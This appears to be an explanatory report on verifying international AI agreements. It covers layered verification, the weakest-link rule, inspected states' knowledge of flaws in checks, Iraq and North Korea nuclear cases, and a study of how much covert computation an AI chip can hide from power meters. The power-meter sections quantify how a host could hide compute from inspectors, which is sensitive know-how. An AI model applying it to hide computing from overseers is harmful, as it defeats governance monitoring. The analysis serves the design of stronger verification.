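# The inspected state's knowledge advantage about weaknesses in its own verification layers

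## Verification layers and the two ways they combine

Verification in arms control means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. The state under inspection (the host) declares what it has and does, and an inspector, which may be another state or an international body, tests that declaration using visits, instruments, interviews and intelligence. The host runs the buildings, houses the monitoring equipment and often controls the equipment's supply chain, so it may learn which part of the verification is weakest before the inspector does. A host that wants to cheat can then choose a method that exploits that weakness. An inspector who ignores this choice will overestimate how risky cheating is for the host.

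Not every host wants to cheat, but one that does will weigh the gain from a violation against the chance of being caught and the penalty that would follow. Inspections can therefore deter violations without ever finding one, if the host thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Much of the writing on AI calls the host the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", terms from computer security.

Nuclear arms control has had decades to refine such methods, but as of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI provides for inspections of this kind. The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). They will also use the dialogue to share methods of testing models, according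 to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of human involvement and other safeguards but described no way of checking them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

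### Four subgoals and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, examines what a working verification system would need. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considers only large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A rule at that scale might require a developer to test a new model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The inspector's method is to account for chip time. If it can trace every large block of chip time to a permitted activity, none is left over for a forbidden one.

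Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. They divided verification into showing that declared uses comply with the rules and showing that nothing large is undeclared, with two subgoals for each. For declared uses, the inspector has to establish that the host really ran the work it declared (subgoal 1.A) and that this work obeys the rules (1.B), since a host might accurately declare a forbidden project and hope that nobody notices. For undeclared uses, the inspector has to establish that known data centers do no large-scale undeclared work (2.A) and that the host has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips (2.B). A large-scale violation is logically impossible if all four claims are true, but any false claim gives the host a route, meaning a way to commit a violation.

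A verification layer is a set of similar checks that covers all four subgoals, so that a complete layer could verify compliance by itself. The paper describes six:

1. On-chip security features make the AI chips themselves keep signed records of what they run, for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, which both sides vet beforehand, copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and the inspector compares it with the declared work.
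3. Analog sensors measure physical signals such as power draw to estimate how much computing took place, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs give staff a narrow, non-public way to report violations and a reason to use it.
5. Interviews with personnel may bring out inconsistencies in the host's story.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals.

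Some layers cover all four subgoals with a single mechanism. For example, an employee can report a false declaration or a hidden building through the same whistleblower program. But inspectors can't attach a power meter to a data center they don't know exists, so the sensor layer needs a different method for subgoal 2.B, such as tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

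Baker and colleagues found that many of the verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that a determined host could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially. The security record of existing chips gives some idea of how far that research has to go. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for anchoring trust in hardware. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are.

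Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, came to much the same view of the technology. They judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed need years of research before they can be used. They thought low-tech inspections could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, if the host let them in. Two years later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, still describe mechanisms of varying maturity and call for more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry before the two countries could settle on practical arrangements.

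### What a detection probability measures

The detection probability of a layer is the chance that, if the host commits a given violation, the layer reveals it in time to matter. The definition includes timing because discovering a forbidden training run a year after the host has put the model to use is too late. It specifies a given violation because a layer's chance of detecting a hidden data center can be very different from its chance of detecting a false report from a known one.

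Inspectors do not know these numbers exactly, because the layers have had so little testing that any figure for one of them is mostly a judgment. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a sensor works as designed, with a detection probability of 0.8, and that it has an unknown defect that cuts the probability to 0.2. The inspector's per-layer estimate, which averages over this uncertainty, is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The true value is either 0.8 or 0.2, which becomes a serious problem once the host knows which. For the rest of this section's arithmetic, though, the probabilities are exact and both sides know them.

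### Alternative routes and stacked layers

Detection probabilities combine by one of two rules, depending on whether the cheater can choose between the obstacles or has to get past all of them.

Where the host can choose between routes, and knows the detection probability on each, it takes the smallest. For routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the inspector's overall chance of detection is

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

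With two routes at 0.9 and 0.3, the answer is 0.3. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would change nothing.

Several layers on the same route are another matter, because the violation has to escape every one of them. Each layer fails to reveal it with probability 1 − p, and if the failures are independent, these miss probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one layer reveals the violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

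Two layers that detect violations with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 together miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of them, so the combined detection probability is 0.7. Even a weak third layer, at 0.1, would raise it to 0.73.

Assessing a real system would require both rules, first multiplying the misses within each route and then taking the minimum across routes. The table below uses invented figures for three layers that cover the four subgoals.

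| Route open to the host | Sensor layer | Whistle-blowers | Intelligence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport the work done (1.A) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Openly declare forbidden work (1.B) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Run undeclared work in a known data center (2.A) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Use a hidden data center (2.B) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

The overall detection probability is 0.42, the smallest figure in the last column. Mixing up the rules gives very different answers. An analyst who took the minimum of all the entries would report 0.1 and conclude that the system is nearly worthless. Multiplying the miss probabilities across all four routes, as if the host had to attempt every kind of violation at once, would give more than 0.99.

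The table also shows where extra effort would help. If the inspector added an independent layer with a detection probability of 0.5 against openly declared violations, the figure for that route would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but the overall result would stay at 0.42. If the inspector used the same layer on hidden data centers instead, that route's figure would rise to 0.71, and the weakest route would then be undeclared work in known data centers, at 0.68.

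Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires that when one layer misses a violation, the others are no more likely to miss it too. In the worst case, every layer misses whatever the best layer misses, and the probability of detecting the hidden data center is that of the best layer alone, 0.2 instead of 0.42. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely" independent, and they identify one overlap on this route. The on-chip layer would address hidden data centers with chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. Before inspectors could rely on those chips, they would have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older computing clusters, probably with satellite images and other non-technical means that the remaining layers also use.

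### The weakest link and its limits

Baker and colleagues call the route with the lowest figure the "weak link" of the system, and its robustness determines the robustness of the whole. This rule applies to subgoals but not to redundant layers within a subgoal, where a poor layer beside a good one does no harm as long as nobody relaxes the good one because of it. To show that a hole in the whistleblower program leaves a hole of the same size in the whole system, a critic would also have to show what the other layers catch on the same route.

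The rule also has an unstated premise. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheater will pick the subgoal where discovery is least likely, which assumes that the cheater knows which subgoal that is. A host without that knowledge, choosing at random among the four routes in the table, would face the average of the last column, about 0.69. Knowing the weakest route lowers the host's chance of discovery by 27 percentage points.

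A gap of that size can change an inspector's verdict. Suppose the inspector starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the host is cheating, its checks never raise false alarms, and it finds nothing. It can then be about 93% confident of compliance against a host that chooses blindly, but only about 87% confident against a host that knows the table. Baker and colleagues mention 90%, which falls between these two results, as a level of confidence that an inspector might accept.

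If the figures are right, 0.42 is also a lower bound, because a misinformed host may choose a riskier route but cannot find a safer one. An inspector who is sure of its probabilities can therefore assume that the host is perfectly informed without being worse off. The difficulty arises when the inspector is unsure of those probabilities.

Baker and colleagues attach two caveats to the rule, with opposite effects. One is that costs may lead a cheater to choose a riskier route. Suppose a violation is worth 100 units to the host if undetected and nothing if detected. A hidden data center escapes detection with probability 0.58, so it is worth about 58, but if building it costs 40, only 18 remain. Undeclared work in an existing data center escapes with probability 0.32 and costs almost nothing extra, so it is worth about 32 and the host prefers it despite the higher risk. This helps the inspector,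 because the actual detection probability is then 0.68 rather than 0.42.

The other caveat is that a host might bring the detection probability below the floor by splitting a violation across several subgoals, for example by running half of a forbidden project in a known data center and half in a hidden one. If each half were as easy to find as the whole, splitting would raise the detection probability to about 0.82, because the host would have to escape detection on both routes. But smaller violations are usually harder to find. If halving the project cut the two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1, the combined probability would be 0.37, lower than any value in the table. Baker and colleagues say only that splitting could help or hurt the host, depending on the probabilities and how they are correlated.

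If the agreement limits undeclared computing to 4,000 chips, a host could use 2,500 for undeclared work and hide another 2,500, staying under the limit in each place while breaking it overall. Checking each half of the framework against a limit of 2,000 adds a buffer that closes this gap. Each half splits again, so the same logic leads to a limit of 1,000 for each of the four subgoals. However, lower limits make it harder to tell a small violation from noise, because many verification methods depend on random samples and approximate measurements.

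## How control of sites, equipment and supply chains becomes knowledge

An inspector can set strict limits for every subgoal and still have to guess how well the checks behind them work. The host usually knows more about which routes or layers are weak. This knowledge advantage can come from the sites, the devices that inspectors leave behind, the suppliers of chips and components, the work under observation and the inspectors' habits.

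### What the host can observe

A host state has the construction drawings and wiring plans of its sites and can ask the people who built them, while an inspector has a declaration, a guided visit and perhaps some overhead photographs. Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium for weapons by a method that uses a great deal of electricity. The power came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away (Tucker, 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Western analysts saw neither a power supply nor a security fence in their photographs, so they thought the plant was unimportant.

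Part of a site's history may exist only in the host's records. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country could have made. Inspectors could not compare what went into the enrichment plant with what came out, because nearly all the material had become waste, which the operators considered worthless and hauled away. Former inspectors describe the solution in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. South Africa handed over 15 years of detailed operating logs from the plant, and an inspector used them to reconstruct the output with a hand calculator before seeing the declared figure. If South Africa had withheld the logs, only it would have known the answer.

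The host also learns from having custody of devices. If inspectors visit a monitored building for two days twice a year, the host has their equipment for the other 361 days and can learn how it behaves and how inspectors respond when it fails. Researchers with physical possession of commercial trusted hardware have defeated its protections. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and they single out the proposal for chips that report their own location. Such a chip would prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and the inspector would still receive correctly signed reports.

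A host that makes its own chips, or has influence over the company that does, can also know how a component differs from its published design. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security problems facing the on-chip layer, and they list matching a scanned chip layout to its design as an open research problem. Supply chains can also inform the inspector, because the advantage goes to whichever side the suppliers cooperate with. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad, and after 1991 inspectors recorded the serial numbers of what they found and wrote to the manufacturers. If a company had sold Iraq five machines and the inspectors had seen one, they went back and asked for the other four.

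The host also decides what the monitored machines do, so it already knows what the inspector uses instruments to find out. Where it can see the readings, as it might with power measurements, it can compare them with what it actually ran. In an AI data center, the host would supply the code and data that an inspector re-runs to check a declaration. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such re-runs as another unsolved problem.

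A state that operates a site also controls the timing of work there. In spring 1994 the IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in a North Korean reactor, to find out whether the fuel had been there since the reactor started up in 1986. North Korea had said that unloading the core would take two months. But the operators used a faster machine, previously unknown to Western intelligence, and worked around the clock, according to US and IAEA officials cited in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994). By 2 June the IAEA could no longer select the rods it needed.

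A host can also learn inspectors' habits, because it sees which rooms they enter, what they carry, what they ask about and what they walk past. Before 1991, inspectors came to Iraq every April and November, which left the inspected buildings free for other uses in between. After 1991, Iraq also bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices and placed agents in the UN's Baghdad organization. When Iraq's armaments chief defected in 1995 and met the head of the UN's inspection commission, he recognized the interpreter as one of his own spies, according to a German press report that Tucker cites.

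A state could know all this if its people pooled their observations, but secret programs make that difficult. A technician who notices a gap in a camera's view may not know that anyone wants to exploit it, and the official planning the violation may never hear about the gap. PNNL's interviewees recall trying for a long time to understand why two Iraqi teams that should have worked together had no contact. They finally put both teams at one table and concluded that the teams simply hated each other. Iraqi progress reports also listed successes that the scientists had not achieved, so the leadership may have understood its own program poorly.

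### Knowing of a flaw, using it and creating it

The claims that the host knows a flaw exists, that it can use the flaw, and that it put the flaw there each need their own evidence, but they are often conflated in arguments about the host's advantage.

Knowing that a flaw exists may give the host no advantage. Intel's count of vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products is public, so an inspector can lower its estimate of the affected chips' reliability as easily as a host can plan around the flaws. The host gains only from flaws the inspector doesn't know of or underrates.

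Using a flaw takes skill, equipment and time without witnesses, and a failed attempt can expose the host. Suppose a layer detects a violation with probability 0.8, which falls to 0.2 if the host succeeds in exploiting a hidden flaw, and suppose that a failed attempt always alerts the inspector. If the attempt succeeds with probability s, the host's overall chance of detection is

0.2s + (1 − s) = 1 − 0.8s.

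This is lower than 0.8 only if s is greater than 0.25, so a host that estimates its chance of success at 0.2 should not exploit the flaw, even if it knows exactly where the flaw is.

Iraq's plans for the Osiraq reactor, which it bought from France in 1976, show how much a state's belief that it can evade inspectors may differ from its ability to do so. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, write that Iraqi planners expected to defeat the inspectors' cameras and secretly make 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. Hamza wrote the original Iraqi plan for acquiring nuclear facilities, and critics have since questioned his reliability as a witness. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, so Iraq never tested the plan. Iraq later irradiated undeclared material in an older, Soviet-supplied research reactor that the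 IAEA inspected, and by July 1991 it had about six grams of secretly produced plutonium to declare. This is evidence that Iraq had some ability to evade inspectors. The amount was roughly a thousandth of the yearly output planned for Osiraq, but results from a smaller reactor don't establish what Osiraq would have yielded.

A host that creates a flaw, for instance by having a supplier alter a component, doesn't need to search for one and can design it to be usable. But it needs accomplices at the supplier and leaves physical evidence in equipment that an inspector may one day take apart. Honest hosts have no reason to plant flaws, so the rate of planted flaws across all hosts understates the rate among cheaters. If one host in five cheats and half of the cheaters have planted a flaw in a particular layer, 10% of all hosts have a planted flaw in that layer, compared with 50% of cheaters. The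 50% figure is the relevant one for estimating the probability of detection, because only cheaters have violations to detect.

### What inspectors know that the host does not

Inspectors also know things that the host does not. They may use analytical methods they have never described to the host, hold intelligence from governments and defectors, and know what similar sites look like in other countries. The host knows its territory well but can only estimate how it looks to someone with that information.

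Iraq misjudged how much UN inspectors knew about its biological weapons program. Western suppliers had told them that in 1988 alone Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. The inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said that the rest had gone to four regional clinics and that all four had burned down in riots. Tucker points out that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, and that the imports did not include the types hospitals use most. The media had also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the media spoil quickly once opened. Iraq would presumably have prepared a more plausible explanation if it had known what the suppliers had told the inspectors.

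A host state can try to find out what inspectors know. Iraqi officials gauged how much the UN had discovered and then admitted about that much, so their declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. In response, the UN agencies began withholding some of their information.

It is harder to say how often inspectors' secrets leaked. Tucker reports that surprise visits after 1992 repeatedly found nothing, and gives Iraqi surveillance of the inspectors as one reason. Some sites did look as if someone had cleaned them before the visit. But some of the later searches of nuclear sites probably found nothing because there was nothing to find. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, written when he was director of the IAEA's Iraq office, records that by early 1994 the country had no weapons-usable nuclear material left and no intact equipment of purely nuclear use. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying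 Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise dates the complete destruction of the nuclear program to the early 1990s. An empty building looks much the same whether Iraq cleared it after a leak or had nothing there to hide.

### Iraq before 1991

Every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons program began at Tuwaitha, a research center south of Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors visited the center twice a year. They had access to two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, and PNNL's interviewees remember hundreds of buildings. According to Baute, Iraq carried out most of its clandestine activities in undeclared buildings there.

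So Iraq knew where the inspectors would and would not go, and what was happening in the places they never saw. The inspectors also knew that their access was limited. In 1981, ten years before the discoveries, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, in which the inspector complained that prior notice, limited authority and other loopholes gave Iraq many opportunities to divert material to uninspected facilities.

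This makes Tuwaitha weaker evidence for a knowledge advantage than it first appears. The weakness in the inspections was public, and Iraq's private knowledge was that it was exploiting that weakness. The inspectors' governments knew the facts about access but gave them too little weight. Baute recalls a general conviction that states would keep their treaty promises, so verifying what they declared seemed sufficient. Under the weakest-link rule, extra visits to the four declared locations would not have helped detect activity in the other buildings.

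Some governments knew more than the inspectors did. Kelley writes that the United States knew about undeclared uranium production at a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim, but the IAEA did not. Western agencies had also followed Iraq's purchases for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, for years. They could do this because Iraq had to buy the technology abroad. Iraq developed its other main enrichment method, which separates uranium with giant electromagnets, almost entirely at home, and one of PNNL's interviewees believes that hardly anyone outside a core group of Iraqis knew of it. Even the information that Western agencies did have was of little use to the inspectors, because the IAEA's governing board had always held that the IAEA should not use information that only some states could provide. Inspectors who include an intelligence layer in their calculations are therefore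 assuming that someone will share the intelligence with them.

The electromagnetic program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. According to Thorne, the first team reached Tuwaitha in May and found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. In one area they had wrecked some buildings further and scattered debris to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya the team noticed a huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the plant made transformers. Experts from the wartime American bomb program studied the team's photographs and recognized a layout for electromagnetic enrichment.

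Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets for uranium enrichment, near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspection team left. A second team followed the discs from one military camp to another, spotted a convoy leaving through a rear exit and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment programs and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

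Tucker believes that Iraq chose the electromagnetic method because almost no American photo analysts were familiar with it. If so, Iraq overlooked the people who had built such plants in the 1940s. Albright and Hamza instead point to an Iraqi study, completed in 1981, that judged the method the most suitable for the country at a time when centrifuges seemed too difficult. The analysts' unfamiliarity may have been only a bonus, and historians should be careful about crediting an inspected state with foresight because its choice happened to hide its work well.

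### North Korea in 1992

In North Korea, the host rather than the inspectors seems to have misjudged a verification layer. In May 1992 its officials told the IAEA that they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. North Korea knew how many campaigns it had run and how much fuel it had removed from its reactor, while the inspectors had only its declaration and what they could measure.

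Inspectors asked for samples, and North Korea agreed. Albright reports that technicians had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and that North Korean officials said some operators received excessive doses of radiation in the process. The inspectors also wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium, and sent the wipes to laboratories in Europe and the United States.

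One analysis measured the age of the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from close to zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R) years.

R is about 0.05 one year after the material is separated, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. A single campaign should therefore have left residues of a single age, but the results suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

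Another test compared the plutonium North Korea had presented against traces in the waste and the glove boxes. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor ends up with a larger share of plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match. They did not, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which again suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared.

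North Korea replied that old waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some US and IAEA officials thought these claims could explain a few of the discrepancies if they accepted North Korea's account of how the reactor had run. But Albright reports no explanation that fits the glove-box measurements.

North Korea apparently let inspectors take wipe samples because it didn't know what the samples could reveal. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first postwar inspection in Iraq and later worked on North Korea, says in PNNL's interviews: "They didn't know what we could learn." The IAEA had only just gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq, and another interviewee points out that nothing obliged North Korea to allow wipe samples until two years later. This is the inspectors' recollection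 of what the other side was thinking, so it deserves some caution. North Korea's behavior does fit it, since a government that expected the laboratories to date its plutonium could have refused.

North Korea took more care with its waste sites, where it had reason to expect scrutiny. A US official told Albright that it had camouflaged two of them not long before inspections began. On 14 September 1992 inspectors visited one, apparently a one-storey building under military control. They saw no sign of a basement and had no equipment that could have found one. The IAEA then received satellite pictures from member states. Early images, taken before the camouflage, showed a two-storey building and, at some stage, trenches running toward the plutonium laboratory. In later images earth covered the lower storey. The other site, which now lay under landscaped ground, had once had the same pattern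 of round and square holes as a waste store beside a Soviet-supplied reactor in Iraq.

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused access to both sites, arguing that they were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June.

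It is debatable whether this detection came in time to matter. Within about three months, the samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but the extra plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms. There were at most a few tens of grams if it came from the research reactor, but there could have been several kilograms if it came from the larger one. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He added that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low. The hurried unloading of the larger reactor in 1994 then removed the best remaining chance of finding out. North Korea had underestimated the laboratories, but it still controlled the reactor and the land around it, and it used that control to hide the most important figure, the amount of extra plutonium.

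### Violations that nobody discovered

Historians can compare Iraq and North Korea because both were caught. A host that found a flaw, used it well and stopped in time would leave no case to study. If ten states had cheated using private knowledge and eight had escaped detection, the public record would contain the same two cases as if only two had tried. The cases therefore cannot show how often hosts have a knowledge advantage or how much it lowers their chance of detection. The apparent balance between the two also means little, because Iraq is a standard example of what inspectors missed and North Korea of what they caught.

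Iraq's main success relied on limits in the access rules, and North Korea's on earthworks and refusals. Neither depended on a secret defect in an inspector's device, which is the kind of flaw that matters most for chips and sensors in a data center. The evidence that discredited North Korea's declaration was also specific to nuclear work. Plutonium leaves residues that a laboratory can date years later, while a finished computing job leaves mostly records, on machines in the host's possession. Kelley, who took part in inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, warns even nuclear inspectors against treating those cases as a template, because the inspectors' powers and the hosts' cooperation varied so much between countries.

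## A measured case: what a power meter cannot tell an inspector

The host controls most of the records left by a finished computing job, but an inspector can use its own meter to measure the electricity the job draws while it runs. Baker and colleagues suggest using such readings to check whether the chips performed more operations than the declared work required. This requires knowing how much energy each operation uses, which they expected to be hard to determine. They thought a reading might leave only a "menu of options", with one operation count if the chip had been training a model and another if it had been running a finished one. The declared number of operations is uncertain too. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

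Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computation a host could run before a power meter showed more energy use than honest work might explain. In their model, the host cannot tamper with the inspector's meter but controls everything behind it.

### One reading, many workloads

The model describes the power that a chip draws at any moment as

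P = r × F + P₀.

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, which includes cooling and the power the chip draws when idle. The host controls all three, but the inspector sees only the total power.

Suppose a chip performs 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, with an overhead of 80 watts. It draws 200 + 80 = 280 watts. It would also draw 280 watts if it performed 200 trillion operations per second at 1 picojoule each. If the overhead were then cut to 60 watts, it could perform 220 trillion operations per second and still draw 280 watts. A more precise meter could not distinguish these cases, because the total power is identical in all three.

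The energy per operation varies so much because transistors use energy mainly when they switch. Short number formats involve less circuitry than long ones, nearby memory takes less energy to reach than distant memory, and a lower voltage reduces the energy of each switch. The energy also depends on the numbers being processed. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that the energy for multiplying two matrices, the central operation in AI, depends less on the values than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several such measurements. In one, random values raised a chip's average power by 67% compared with fixed values, although the matrices were the same size and the chip ran slightly slower.

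### The energy budget and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the chip's declared capacity. Declared capacity, C_max, is the number of operations the chip could perform during the observation period if it ran at top speed in the number format the host declared.

An inspector has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the host declares C_dec operations, they could honestly have cost as much as r_high each, with overhead energy as high as E_high. A cheater keeps both low, at r_low and E_low, and spends the difference on C_hid hidden operations that cost r_hid each. The total looks honest as long as

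r_low × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E_low ≤ r_high × C_dec + E_high.

Solving for C_hid, dividing by C_max and writing h for the declared share of capacity, C_dec / C_max, gives the energy limit:

β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hid + (E_high − E_low) / (r_hid × C_max).

The term with h grows with the amount of declared work and with the uncertainty about its energy per operation, so a busy host can hide more work than an idle one. The other term is the slack in the overhead, which exists even if the host declares no work. Both are divided by r_hid because a spare joule powers more hidden operations when each one uses less energy.

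Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period and leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ.

The host has to stay within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. If a chip spends half its time on declared work and its hidden work uses a format twice as fast, the capacity limit is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The chip can then do as many hidden operations in the free half of the period as it could do in the declared format over the whole period. If the declared work took less time, the limit would be above 1. This is physically possible because C_max counts operations at the declared format's speed, and the hidden ones run faster.

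### What the A100 measurements showed

The team tested the model on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. They multiplied matrices using five number formats, six kinds of data and two patterns of memory use, and measured the energy per operation for all 60 combinations. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a ratio of about 25. Changing the format alone shifted the energy by a factor of 13.5, changing the data by 1.88 and changing the memory pattern by only 1.04.

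An inspector who can confirm the declared format therefore removes most of this spread, and the study's main result assumes that the inspector can. For declared work with 16-bit numbers, the remaining range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Overhead ran from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, after the team widened its readings by 5% in each direction to allow for meter error. Hidden operations were cheapest with 8-bit numbers, at no less than 0.51 picojoules each, and Nvidia's specifications give the A100 twice the speed in that format. At its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the energy limit is

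β_energy = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

The limits then vary with the declared share of capacity as follows.

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The worst case for the inspector is 1.16, where the two limits meet. Below that point the host runs short of spare energy, and above it, it runs short of time. At that point, a chip could hide in one day as many operations as it could finish in almost 28 hours at full speed in the declared format.

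This worst case sets every uncertain quantity to its most favorable value for the host at once, which may not be possible for any real workload. It also relies on published peak speeds. At the speeds the team reached, 8-bit work was only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, which lowers the worst case to 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of the room a cheater could use in practice by building runs that combined declared and hidden work and comparing their energy use with that of honest runs. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, they hid another 41%, almost twice as much, without triggering the energy test. The formula allows 72% at that level, so the runs used a little over half of the theoretical room. The cheating run that used the most energy stayed below the alarm threshold by a thin margin, less than 1% of the honest average.

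The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. But these are counts of operations, and some operations are more useful than others. The hidden ones in the test used 0.54 picojoules each, about a fifth of what the team measured separately for realistic AI work. The test shows that the meter can miss a large number of operations, but not that a host could hide the same number of useful ones.

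### What would lower beta

More information about the host's chips, or stronger assumptions about its plans, would narrow the ranges in the formula. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| The inspector confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector observes clock speed and memory use, and re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
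| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The figure of 0.34 depends on how closely the inspector's hardware matches the host's. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the energy used per operation differs by 0.05 picojoules between the two, somewhat more than they found between A100s of the same model. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54. The inspector must also know the clock speed, because chips need a higher voltage to run faster and the voltage changes the energy used by every operation. Without that information, re-running the work would lower β only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to get it, none of which is ready for use: the chip could report its own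 speed in a form the inspector can trust, the site could lock the speed, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the host, not on anything the inspector observes. The floor of 0.51 picojoules was measured by multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When the team ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so a spare joule could power only about a fifth as many operations. That result covers two configurations of one model. A host that had found a way to do useful work with less energy per operation could exceed 0.071, and the inspector would have no reason to suspect it.

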